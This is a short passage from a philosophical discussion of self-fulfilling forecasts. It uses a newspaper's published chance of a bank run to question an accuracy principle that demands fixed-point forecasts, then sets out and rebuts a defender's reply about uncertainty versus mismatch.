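The accuracy principle needs this separate requirement, and the combination is awkward. If the newspaper printed 91% instead of 90%, it would misstate the chance of a run by less than half a percentage point and reduce its expected loss from 0.09 to 0.085. It can't do this under the principle, because 91% isn't a fixed point. Yet when the highest fixed point was 89% instead of 90%, a difference of 0.008 in expected loss determined whether the chance of a run was 10% or 89%.

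A defender can reply that, of the two parts of the loss, the mismatch with the chance is a fault in the forecast, whereas uncertainty is a feature of the world. Removing the fault therefore comes first, which explains why no reduction in uncertainty can make up for even a small mismatch. But if uncertainty isn't a fault in the forecast, we are back to asking why producing less of it should make a forecast more rational. If it is a fault, the defender still has to explain why the newspaper may not accept an error of less than half a point to reduce uncertainty.
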